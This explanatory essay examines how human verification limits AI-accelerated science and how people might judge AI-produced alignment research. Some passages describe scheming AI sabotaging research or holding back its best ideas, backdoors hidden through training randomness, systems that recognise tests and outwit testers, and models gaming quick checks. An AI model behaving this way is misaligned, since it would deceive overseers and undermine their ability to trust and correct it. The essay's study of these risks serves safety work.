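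| Plan | Time to generate | Time to check | Time to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | About nine hours of training for the original 2017 program | A 100-game match against a rival program, duration unknown | Four grandmasters improved on puzzles about a few concepts, hours unknown |
| Gravitational-wave detector designs | Unknown | Simulated only, time unknown | Months for one design, and some remain unexplained |
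| OpenAI's unit-distance result | Unknown | Unknown | A human-written account the same month, hours unknown |
| OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof | Unknown | Specialists still reviewing it after 16 days | Unknown |
| Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof | About six weeks | One day | Unfinished after ten days, with estimates from months to years |
| Masullo's manuscript | Nearly 12 years, unfinished | Problems reported within about eight hours, no verdict yet | Unknown for readers other than the author |
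| Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, without AI | Several years | About three years | The same three years, because people checked it by understanding it |

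## How much human checking slows AI-assisted science

Mathematicians may need far longer to understand the Riemann proof than Alpöge and Claude took to produce it. If a laboratory won't act on a plan until people have checked or understood it, the time they need largely determines how much time the AI saves.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose a research project used to take 12 months, and people spent 3 of those months checking the result. An AI system now does the other 9 months of work 100 times faster, in just under three days, but the checking still takes 3 months. The whole project is about 3.9 times faster. Even if the system did its part instantly, the project would be only 4 times faster.

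In general, if human checking took a share *h* of the original time and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. With an AI system 10 times faster than people, the project's speed-up is 3.1. Using a system 100 times faster than people raises that to 3.9, while keeping the original system and halving the checking time raises it to 5.

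The formula assumes that checking takes as long as it used to, but it may take longer because people learn a lot about a plan by making it themselves. If they need 24 months of study to understand the AI system's plan, the project takes twice as long as it did without AI. If AI help cuts that study tenfold, to 2.4 months, the speed-up is about 4.8. This exceeds the old ceiling of 4 because the study is shorter than the original 3 months of checking. It is hard to know whether a tenfold cut is realistic. The compact version of the Riemann proof is far shorter than the original, but nobody knows how many hours of study that will save.

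### The queue

A faster AI system also produces more plans. Suppose ten arrive each month and the laboratory can check four. After a year, 72 plans are waiting, and if people check them in order, the next to arrive will wait 18 months. After another year, the wait will be three years. If the system produced twenty plans a month, the laboratory would still check only four.

A laboratory that could pick out the best four plans each month would lose little by leaving the other six in the queue. But to pick them, it needs a quick check that reliably separates good plans from bad, and AI systems can learn to pass quick checks with bad plans. The laboratory could also hire more checkers or ask for fewer plans. The easiest response is to check each plan less carefully, because this needs no budget approval and nobody has to acknowledge it.

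### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Software companies already have this problem. To change a product's code, programmers submit a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reads the change before merging it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

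Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI use and the rest to a company-wide trend. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The company didn't wait for people to read every pull request. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Each person apparently did about as much careful reviewing as before, and the extra code was approved without comment or got no human review.

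So the company avoided much of the delay by doing less human checking. Quality didn't obviously suffer. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data didn't cover outages, undiscovered faults or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which didn't limit its AI spending and whose developers chose when to start using AI.

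AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than other changes of similar size. About four in ten developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) felt pressure to review faster. Some interviewees said they couldn't tell how deeply to review a change without knowing how its author had used AI. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

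### Seventeen times as much code

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

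| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and design decisions. How much of a gain survives a stage depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero it doesn't help at all, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. The researchers' estimate is 0.25. If AI multiplies the input to a stage by *A*, that stage's output grows by a factor of

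[θ*A*ᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/*p*), where *p* = 1 − 1/σ

Here θ means that 1% more of that input gives about θ% more output from the stage. If σ is 0.5, this becomes the speed-up formula, with θ in place of 1 − *h* and *A* in place of *s*. For θ = 0.75, the ceiling with an unlimited supply of code is again 4. If σ is 0.25, the ceiling falls to about 1.6. The calculation holds human effort at later stages fixed, but developers could use some of the time they save to do more reviewing.

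Checking probably explains only part of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3. People also have to decide what is worth building, and a release may now contain more than it used to. Faster checking also wouldn't necessarily make the software more useful. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in the first three months after release.

### Checking 722 mathematical manuscripts

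On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, which gave mathematicians a large amount of work to check at once. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

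The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. If each group has one main result, about 216 main results had no machine-checked proof at that point. The number of withdrawals doesn't show how many of the other manuscripts are sound, since people can find errors only in the ones they examine.

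If a specialist needed two weeks to check each group, checking all 372 would take more than 15 working years. Two weeks seems optimistic, since specialists were still reviewing the quasi-Riemann proof after 16 days. Many specialists could work in parallel, but they would have to put off their own research.

Some of the writing makes checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

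Formal proof can take much less time than human checking. According to Mint, OpenAI reported that its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. Mathematicians still have to judge the assumptions and learn from the argument. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

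Terence Tao had already described this change in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. He said that AI "has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero" and that the bottleneck is now verifying and evaluating the ideas. His own papers now have more code, graphics and literature research, but he says he wouldn't write them much faster without those additions, because he still does the central mathematics with pen and paper. He compares journals and conferences to narrow roads built before cars. He would build separate routes for AI systems, such as libraries of rough machine-made proofs that people then improve, rather than try to make the systems write ordinary papers.

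### Who pays when nobody checks

The software company had good reasons to let code through without human review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which many firms would do the same. In the model, the cost of having AI do a task falls rapidly as computing improves, but the cost of checking falls much less, because checking takes human time and experience, and people sometimes have to wait to see how things turn out. More and more tasks therefore become cheap for AI to do but too expensive for people to check. Catalini and colleagues conclude that people's capacity to verify will replace intelligence as the main limit on economic growth. They point out that the first popular AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which users could judge in seconds.

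A firm that skips a check keeps the savings, but other people bear some of the harm if the work is bad. If the physicists built their reactor without 24 months of study, the laboratory would get its power sooner and the neighbours would share the risk. Catalini and colleagues want firms to be liable for such harm, and governments to treat checking infrastructure as a public good. They also warn that experienced checkers may become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work.

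Their argument depends on human checking staying slow. That seems right for a reactor whose walls may take twenty years to fail, but less convincing for a formal proof. The fastest proof checker checked the Riemann proof in minutes, and people can reuse it on the next proof. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. A proof checker avoids that problem because it applies fixed rules.

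The results of He et al. fit the model's prediction that firms will use work nobody has checked. They don't yet show the build-up of hidden faults that the model also predicts, but counting reversed changes would miss any fault nobody had noticed.

### Papers that are cheaper to check

Authors could also make their work easier to check. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that a scientist has in mind something like a network, in which evidence and assumptions support claims. A paper flattens this network into prose, so each reader has to reconstruct the argument.

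Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a *blueprint*. Each claim, assumption, definition and piece of evidence gets its own entry, and links show which entries support or contradict which others. If a physicist doubted one measurement of the reactor's wall material, she could follow the links to every conclusion that depends on it. Mathematicians already divide large Lean projects in a similar way, so a volunteer can work on one small piece without mastering the whole proof.

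Suppose a blueprint takes its author 40 extra hours and saves each checker 5. It recovers that time once eight people have used it, so it makes sense for a reactor design but perhaps not for a paper that only two referees will check. Ma has built a prototype and accepts that dividing an argument well takes expert judgement. An AI system that can write a plausible paper could probably write a plausible blueprint too. Readers could then check each link more easily, but they could miss an assumption the system left out, because the blueprint would have no entry for it. Ma limits the proposal to checking whether claims follow from their evidence, so readers would still have to judge whether the work is new or important.

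Ma doubts that better AI checkers would be enough to solve the problem. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, and even a better checker still has to work through each of them. People who profit from publishing in bulk could also keep using unreliable systems.

An easier improvement would be for developers of AI research systems to share better records. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. To repeat such a system's experiment, a reader needs its code and either the starting values for any random choices or a log of what the system did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems and reports that 83% came with code but only 38% came with starting values or logs.

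Journals and universities can also slow the flow of new papers. Ma cites a large preprint site that decided in October 2025 to accept survey articles in computer science only after peer review. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates asks journals to make authors explain what is new, why it matters and what AI contributed. He also wants universities and funders to stop judging quality by the number of publications. Fewer papers would give reviewers more time for each one, but these measures could turn away some good work whose importance isn't yet obvious.

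### When experiments take longer than checking

Luuk argues that experiments, rather than human checking, set the pace of science, because intelligence can't make them run faster. Luuk's simulation compared fast digital tests with slow physical ones. In the model, an ordinary researcher deliberately picks the best available hypothesis 10% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, so a system that always picks the best one can be at most ten times faster, however hard the problem is.

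The speed-up formula can include experiments. Suppose the 12-month project consists of 6 months of experiments, 3 of human checking and 3 of other work, and AI speeds up only the other work, by a factor of 100. The project now takes about 9 months, a speed-up of about 1.3. Removing the checks would raise the speed-up to about 2, and so would keeping them and halving the time spent on experiments.

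Whether testing or human study causes more of the delay depends on the field. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, took years to test, so an extra month of experts studying the molecule would have added little to the total time. A proof needs no laboratory experiments, so if people insist on understanding it, studying it accounts for most of the delay.

Luuk's simulation also suggests that people can slow a fast system considerably. In the digital field, a superintelligent system finished 8.6 times sooner than an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times sooner when ten of the hundred possible advances needed slow authorisation. The delays affect the faster system more because it spends less time on everything else. Luuk regards such delays as useful for safety.

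Adding the stages together also assumes that people finish one before starting the next. The physicists could study the magnetic field while a small reactor was being built and tested. If the reactor took three years and the study took two, they would finish a year before the last test results came in, and the study wouldn't delay the project. But this only works if the small reactor is safe to run before they understand it. If the first experiment is itself dangerous, they have to finish the study before running it.

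## Checking AI-made research on AI safety

For some plans, the first real test is also the dangerous step, and a method for making superhuman AI safe may be one of them. Suppose a company wants to build an AI system far more capable than its engineers. It asks its existing systems how to train the new one so that it won't lie to people or try to take control. They produce a training method and two hundred pages of reasons why it should work. The engineers can try the method on smaller models, but they have to build the new system to learn whether the method works on it, and they may not get a second attempt if the method fails.

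Many plans for superhuman AI depend on AI to develop safety methods. Researchers call this work *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the main reason for handing this work to AI, which is that people will probably run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still waits for humans. He also thinks building an AI that can safely do alignment research is a more realistic goal than solving the whole alignment problem directly. A superintelligent system that people could trust would be able to do this research safely, so building a weaker system that can do it should be no harder, and is probably much easier.

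OpenAI adopted a plan of this kind in 2023. In AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, one of the project's two leaders says the aim was to solve the alignment problem within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level and having it do the rest. OpenAI dissolved the team a year later, after both leaders left, but other researchers have kept working on the idea.

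### Leike's case for evaluating instead of doing

Leike (2022) had already explained why he expected this to work in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. People wouldn't need to solve alignment completely, only to build a system that could make more progress on it than they can. The system wouldn't need an internet connection, a long-term memory or goals of its own. It also wouldn't have to compete with commercial products, so its developers could accept safety measures that made it slower. People would spend their time evaluating the system's research instead of doing most of the research themselves.

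This saves time only if evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Leike's evidence comes mostly from other activities. Football crowds can tell who is winning, and people who couldn't build a smartphone can compare two. He admits that buyers judge nutritional supplements poorly, because they would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in the bottle.

Leike's closest comparison is with NeurIPS, a large AI conference that once had two committees review the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike considers impressive given that reviewing takes about an eightieth of the effort of writing.

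Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted 25 papers out of 100, roughly the usual rate at the conference, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of papers on average, mostly by rejecting the same ones. At 77% agreement, each committee rejects 11 or 12 of the 25 papers that the other accepts. The reviewers are clearly detecting some difference between papers, but a company choosing a safety method would want a judgement that depended less on who reviewed it. Committees can also agree and be wrong. Leike limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

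His better argument is that if people can't evaluate alignment research, then research done entirely by humans has the same problem, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anybody else to use it. But Carlsmith points out that people reviewing a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have that reason with an AI system, and would then have to find more of the faults by reading.

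Critics of Leike's plan also argued that people are convinced too easily. One gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. Designing it took much less work than learning which kinds of attack to guard against, and still nobody can prove it secure. This suggests that evaluating a cipher seems easy only because cryptographers spent decades learning how, and alignment research is a much younger field.

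Another critic supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would actually work. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, which is effectively zero. The same calculation would apply to human proposals, yet human research isn't hopeless, because people don't pick at random. They try to work out what is true and discard ideas that fail. So the calculation doesn't rule out AI research, but much depends on whether training has taught the system to look for proposals that work or for proposals that reviewers like.

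Leike is cautious about deliberate sabotage. He notes that someone can give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know about this method would approve the training code. Like Wentworth, Leike thinks rewriting a program might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, at least when people don't dare run the program.

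Leike would throw away work that nobody can evaluate. If a system writes a program that relies on a hunch that some number is prime, but can't give evidence for it, people should reject the program even though the hunch may be right. They might then have to use slower code or do the task themselves. Leike didn't expect this to happen often. His team had compared the flaws a model could detect in its own answers with the flaws it mentioned when asked for criticism. The gap was surprisingly small, but it worried him that the gap wasn't smaller in larger models.

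Automating alignment research also raises a problem of timing. Most of it is ordinary machine-learning work such as writing code and training models, so a system that can automate it can also automate the work of making AI more capable. Leike replied that companies will automate capabilities work anyway. He argued that they can then move computing power to safety whenever it falls behind, which is easier than persuading colleagues to stop doing something they find exciting. A reader of his post worried that safety work would still always lag, and that the lag would become dangerous once the systems were powerful enough.

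### Why arguments are harder to judge than experiments

"Alignment research" covers very different kinds of work. Carlsmith sorts it by how people can tell whether it is any good.

| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether an agreed measurement improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether penalising bad intentions in a model's notes stops it cheating or only hides the cheating |
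| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing | Working out how a future system might get around its safeguards |

Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people have to judge it before any experiment or proof can settle the question, however clever or abstract the work is. Philosophy is his standard example. Forecasting the distant future also counts, because the answer arrives too late. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

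He is fairly optimistic about the experimental work. Scientists have a good record of agreeing on which results in physics and biology hold up, and experiments on AI models are unusually convenient. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and run it again within hours, whereas a neuroscientist has very limited access to a living brain.

People's record on conceptual questions is much worse. Philosophers have disagreed about the same problems for centuries. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on his long dispute with Christiano. Yudkowsky said people had spent ten years trying to decide which of the two was right about AI, even though both were human and, he believed, honest. If people couldn't settle that, he asked, how would they verify arguments from something alien that might be lying?

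The company's two hundred pages probably contain all three kinds of work. A table showing that the method reduced lying from 8% to 1% of test questions would be number-go-up work. An explanation of what the training changed inside the model would be normal science, because other researchers could alter that part and see whether the lying came back. A chapter arguing that the method will also work on a system that can recognise tests and outwit its testers would be conceptual work. The engineers could check the first two parts quite well but still have no good way to judge the conceptual chapter, which is the one they most need.

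A mistake in that chapter could also be much worse than an ordinary research mistake. If AI systems give bad advice about making a model more capable, the training run fails and the company tries again. But if the mistake is in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, the company may discover it only after the system has done serious harm.

### Using the easier research to check the harder

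Carlsmith would first automate experimental work, then use an enormous amount of it to find out which evaluation methods can be trusted. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, through debate or another method. If they regularly reached the right answers, that would be evidence that the method lets people judge work beyond their expertise.

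Conceptual work is harder to test like this because it has fewer agreed answers, but he has several suggestions. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it to forecast events that have since happened. They could even build a simulated society, ask for predictions about it, and run the simulation to check them.

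Some of these experiments would test the AI researcher instead of its work. Suppose people can grade problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a system on problems of difficulty 1 and check whether it stays accurate and honest at difficulty 2. If it does, they have some reason to expect the same at difficulty 3. This inference fails if the system behaves well only because it knows people can grade the answers.

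All of these tests require somebody to know the answer. People who plant mistakes in an argument choose mistakes they can think of, and an AI system's argument about superintelligence might go wrong in a way nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's programme could still be useful for showing that an evaluation method is bad, because a company shouldn't rely on a method that misses planted mistakes when it decides whether to build something dangerous.

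Carlsmith argues that using AI research to decide whether to trust AI research need not be circular, since nobody has to solve physics before building a system that can do physics. He is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher using the kind of experimental work they already do. But he accepts that the safety case for that researcher would be partly conceptual, because many different experiments have to be combined into one judgement of risk. People would have to make that judgement mostly without AI help.

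The plan is harder to carry out if the AI is scheming, because a system with aims of its own could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first systems capable of this research may well not scheme, partly because they could work on short, limited tasks. If they did scheme, he would first look for another plan. As a temporary last resort, he would be more willing to accept experimental results from them than conceptual ones, because people can repeat an experiment without trusting whoever proposed it.

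He also accepts that building a safe superintelligence probably requires a deep understanding of how it works, but he doesn't think humans need to have that understanding, because AI systems would be doing the building by then. People would be in the same position with the argument that the superintelligence is safe as they are with the Riemann proof, except that no proof assistant could certify the safety argument.

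### Telling real solutions from false ones

Nate Soares of MIRI is much less hopeful. He imagines that governments have somehow halted AI development and officials must decide which companies may continue. One company reports that its AI almost never says anything offensive. Another says that its system can't yet deceive people in tests. A third has set its AI systems to report on each other. Soares doesn't think the officials could tell which of these claims, if any, amounted to a solution. He suspects the right answer would be that nobody understands the systems well enough to continue. But the people who want to continue would have most of the money and status, and officials would find it hard to keep refusing everyone if they couldn't say what was missing.

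Soares describes evidence that would help. Researchers could show that they understood a trained system by hand-writing small programs that do parts of what it does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could also predict its strange failures. Officials could then listen to several teams that had passed such tests and had competing theories about what would happen in larger systems. Much the same tests would show whether the physicists understood their magnetic field. Soares wants people to understand the system before they continue, while Carlsmith would settle for a method of evaluation that has worked on many other questions.

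Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about how much good behaviour under observation shows. Carlsmith says he can know a man called Bob well enough to be quite confident that Bob won't stab him with a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. Soares imagines a town testing a different Bob as a mock dictator before making him dictator of a country. This Bob would know that the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he'd do with a real army.

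Both examples are convincing, but people have more experience with one than the other. They have handed knives to many others, so they know what sort of person uses one on a friend. They have much less experience of absolute power, and what they have is discouraging. Nobody has any experience of systems much more capable than humans, so the company's situation is closer to that of the dictator's country. Unlike the townspeople, the company can look inside its candidate, but to interpret what it finds, it needs the kind of theory that Soares says is missing.

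Even a good theory can fail when people first use it in new conditions. Soares gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which made accurate predictions in a huge range of cases but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

### Evidence that stops at human level

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar worry about the methods AI companies use now, because all the evidence for those methods comes from models that aren't superintelligent. He told Reed he is less confident than many people at the companies that models will keep behaving well once they pass human level.

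He bases some of this on a model called Sparrow, which he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions and to avoid racist remarks, and it did both fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry. Its answers to questions remained inoffensive, but it would readily write horribly racist poems. Its training against racism hadn't carried over from answers to poetry. The team could see the problem and change the training, but a company whose superhuman system failed in a similar way might not be able to.

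Irving has disagreed with Dario Amodei about this since they worked together at OpenAI around 2018. Irving recalls that Amodei thought good behaviour would generalise if developers trained it into a model and then made the model larger. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but thinks companies are relying on this too much.

Leike now sounds closer to Irving than his 2022 post might suggest. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. In a discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a more optimistic commenter grants that no model is reliably smarter than people, but says that current models are quite smart and well aligned, and can monitor the next generation, which could then monitor the one after it. This plan is reasonable if each generation is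 only slightly more capable than the last. If AI research speeds up a lot, the gaps between generations may grow, and people will have less time to examine each generation.

Irving's own proposal is to do more theory. Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded, plans to build mathematical models and small experiments that reproduce particular difficulties of overseeing something smarter than oneself. It might find, for example, that one family of training methods fails when it meets a certain obstacle, and companies would then know to abandon those methods. AI systems could do a lot of this work by proposing theorems, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. Somebody would still have to judge whether the mathematics fits the real system, as with the reactor's world model, and that judgement is conceptual in Carlsmith's terms.

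### What automated researchers have achieved so far

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten failures set as targets, and compared their performance with that of 28 human researchers. For the company with the new training method, the kind of task matters more than which side did better. Somebody had already identified each failure, and the researchers could measure whether a change reduced it. This is number-go-up work in Carlsmith's sense. It is useful, but the hard conceptual step of deciding which failures to look for came before the automated work began.

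In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less well-defined work. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This was research on AI in general, and most of it was normal science, in which people have to judge both whether the code runs and whether the experiment answers the question.

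Two cases are too few to say how often agents fail at such work. They do give Leike's plan some support, since the human experts didn't simply accept what the agents gave them. But these experts had already worked on the same questions. Under Leike's plan, people would leave most of the research to AI and evaluate answers to questions they had never studied. The study doesn't show how well the experts would have judged the results without their earlier work.

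Neither study tested whether people can judge a claim about a system that nobody has built. Suppose Anthropic's automated researchers fixed a thousand measured failures instead of ten. The company could then be confident that AI is good at reducing failures people know how to measure. To conclude that its new system will be safe, the company would also have to assume that the system has no other kinds of important failures, and that the fixes will still work when the system is capable enough to notice what the tests are measuring. Fixing more measured failures is only weak evidence for either assumption.

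Testing across generations of models would be more relevant. Suppose the company's method has worked on eight generations in a row, each more capable than the last. Even if every generation were an independent trial with the same chance of failure, a method that fails 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of eight successes (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Running a million tests on each generation wouldn't change this much, because there would still be only eight generations. And those eight wouldn't be a representative sample for the ninth if it were the first to be more capable than the people testing it.

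Carlsmith's partial answer is that if a superintelligent system can't take over as soon as it exists, researchers can experiment on it directly instead of extrapolating from weaker models. He thinks the system would be much easier to contain if people only examined its internals. The company could then replace some of its two hundred pages of argument with measurements. It would still have to decide before building the system that the containment would hold, but that is a much narrower claim than that the system will be safe to use.

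## Deciding when to wait for understanding

The physicists could spend another year studying the magnetic field before they build anything. Whether they should depends on how likely a hidden flaw is, how much harm it would do, and what would be lost by waiting.

Let *p* be the chance that the design has a hidden fatal flaw, *d* the chance that further study would find it, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Each of *m* months of delay costs *c*. Waiting pays when

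*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *m*

The left side is the average loss that study prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it. Measuring both in months of the benefits people would get from a working reactor makes *c* equal to 1. Suppose *p* is 2%, *d* is 80%, and a fatal flaw would be as bad as losing 1,000 months of those benefits, or about 83 years. Study then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 months of benefits. If the study takes 12 months, the physicists should wait. If it takes 24, they should build, despite a 2% chance of disaster.

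The rule compares the whole wait with no wait, so following it can mean missing a better, shorter wait. Suppose the first six months of study have a 55% chance of finding the flaw, if there is one, and six more raise that to 80%. The first six months prevent an average loss of 11, and the delay causes a loss of 6. The next six prevent an average loss of 5, and the delay causes another loss of 6. A year of study is better than none, but stopping after six months is better still, unless the physicists have by then learned something that makes a flaw seem more likely.

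### When a rival won't wait

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival laboratory will build the same reactor without checking it. If the rival builds it, the flaw will cause the damage anyway and the physicists' study will prevent nothing. The average gain from studying therefore falls from 16 to 8, so even a 12-month wait is no longer worthwhile, although the design is as dangerous as before. The 12-month wait is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival building the reactor is below 25%.

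This assumes that the rival's failure hurts everyone. A bad reactor would mostly hurt the rival's neighbours, and the physicists could learn from the accident, which would be a reason to wait. The assumption fits much better for an AI system that nobody can control.

If the rival makes the same calculation, each laboratory's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. The table shows the average loss to one laboratory, assuming the two share their findings.

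| | Rival waits 12 months | Rival builds at once |
|---|---|---|
| You wait 12 months | 16 | 32 |
| You build at once | 20 | 20 |

Building at once brings a loss of 2% of 1,000, or 20. If both laboratories wait, each loses 12 from the delay and 4 from the flaws that study misses, for a total of 16. A laboratory that waits alone still bears the loss from the delay but gets no protection.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as unable to slow down on their own. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. The problem in the table is easier, because a lab that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. Inspectors who could confirm that both labs had stopped might be enough to solve it.

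But suppose finishing first is also worth 10, and laboratories that move together have an equal chance of it. If its rival waits, a laboratory now loses 11 by waiting and only 10 by building. Both laboratories build, and each loses 15, when each would have lost 11 if both had waited. Inspectors can't fix that by themselves, because each laboratory would want to build even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Somebody has to increase the loss from building early. AI companies competing for customers are probably closer to this case.

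A lead over a rival and faster checking both make waiting easier without any agreement. A laboratory that is four months ahead can study for four months before its rival is able to build. If AI critics cut the study from 12 months to 6 without missing more flaws, it would prevent an average loss of 8 months, more than the time it takes, so it would be worth doing even with a 50% chance that the rival goes ahead.

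### Where the rule breaks down

The rule compares averages, which makes sense for people who can take many similar risks and make up their losses. It is a poor guide when losses can't be recovered. If a society takes 50 risks, each with a 2% chance of destroying it, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving them all (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), however good the average result looked each time.

Such a loss is also hard to quantify. If *L* were a million instead of 1,000, another month of study would be worthwhile for a 0.005% chance of finding the flaw. People would then keep studying for as long as anybody could think of something to check. They could instead set a maximum acceptable *p* in advance and reject any plan above it, whatever its benefits. This avoids assigning a value to *L*, but people still have to know *p*.

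Nobody knows *p* for a new kind of plan. If it is 0.2%, the study in the example is worth a delay of about seven weeks. If it is 10%, the study is worth a delay of more than six years. The physicists don't need an exact figure, because a 12-month wait is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1.5%. But to be 95% confident that *p* is below that, they would need about 200 comparable designs without a failure. The AI system's record of two hundred sound designs would be just enough, but only if those designs were comparable to this unfamiliar one.

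The person deciding may also not be the one who would suffer. A laboratory that would bear only a fifth of the loss counts a gain of 3.2 instead of 16, so it would wait three months when everyone else would want it to wait twelve. Liability is one remedy. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obey new safety laws, but says that liability isn't enough on its own. That must be right for the worst losses, because a bankrupt company can't pay and there may be no survivors to sue it.

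### Which plans need understanding

Since *p* is hard to estimate, it often helps to ask whether people could undo the plan and whether they could try it in stages. The answers suggest which of the four grounds for acceptance would be enough.

| Can people undo it? | Can they try it in stages? | Example | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
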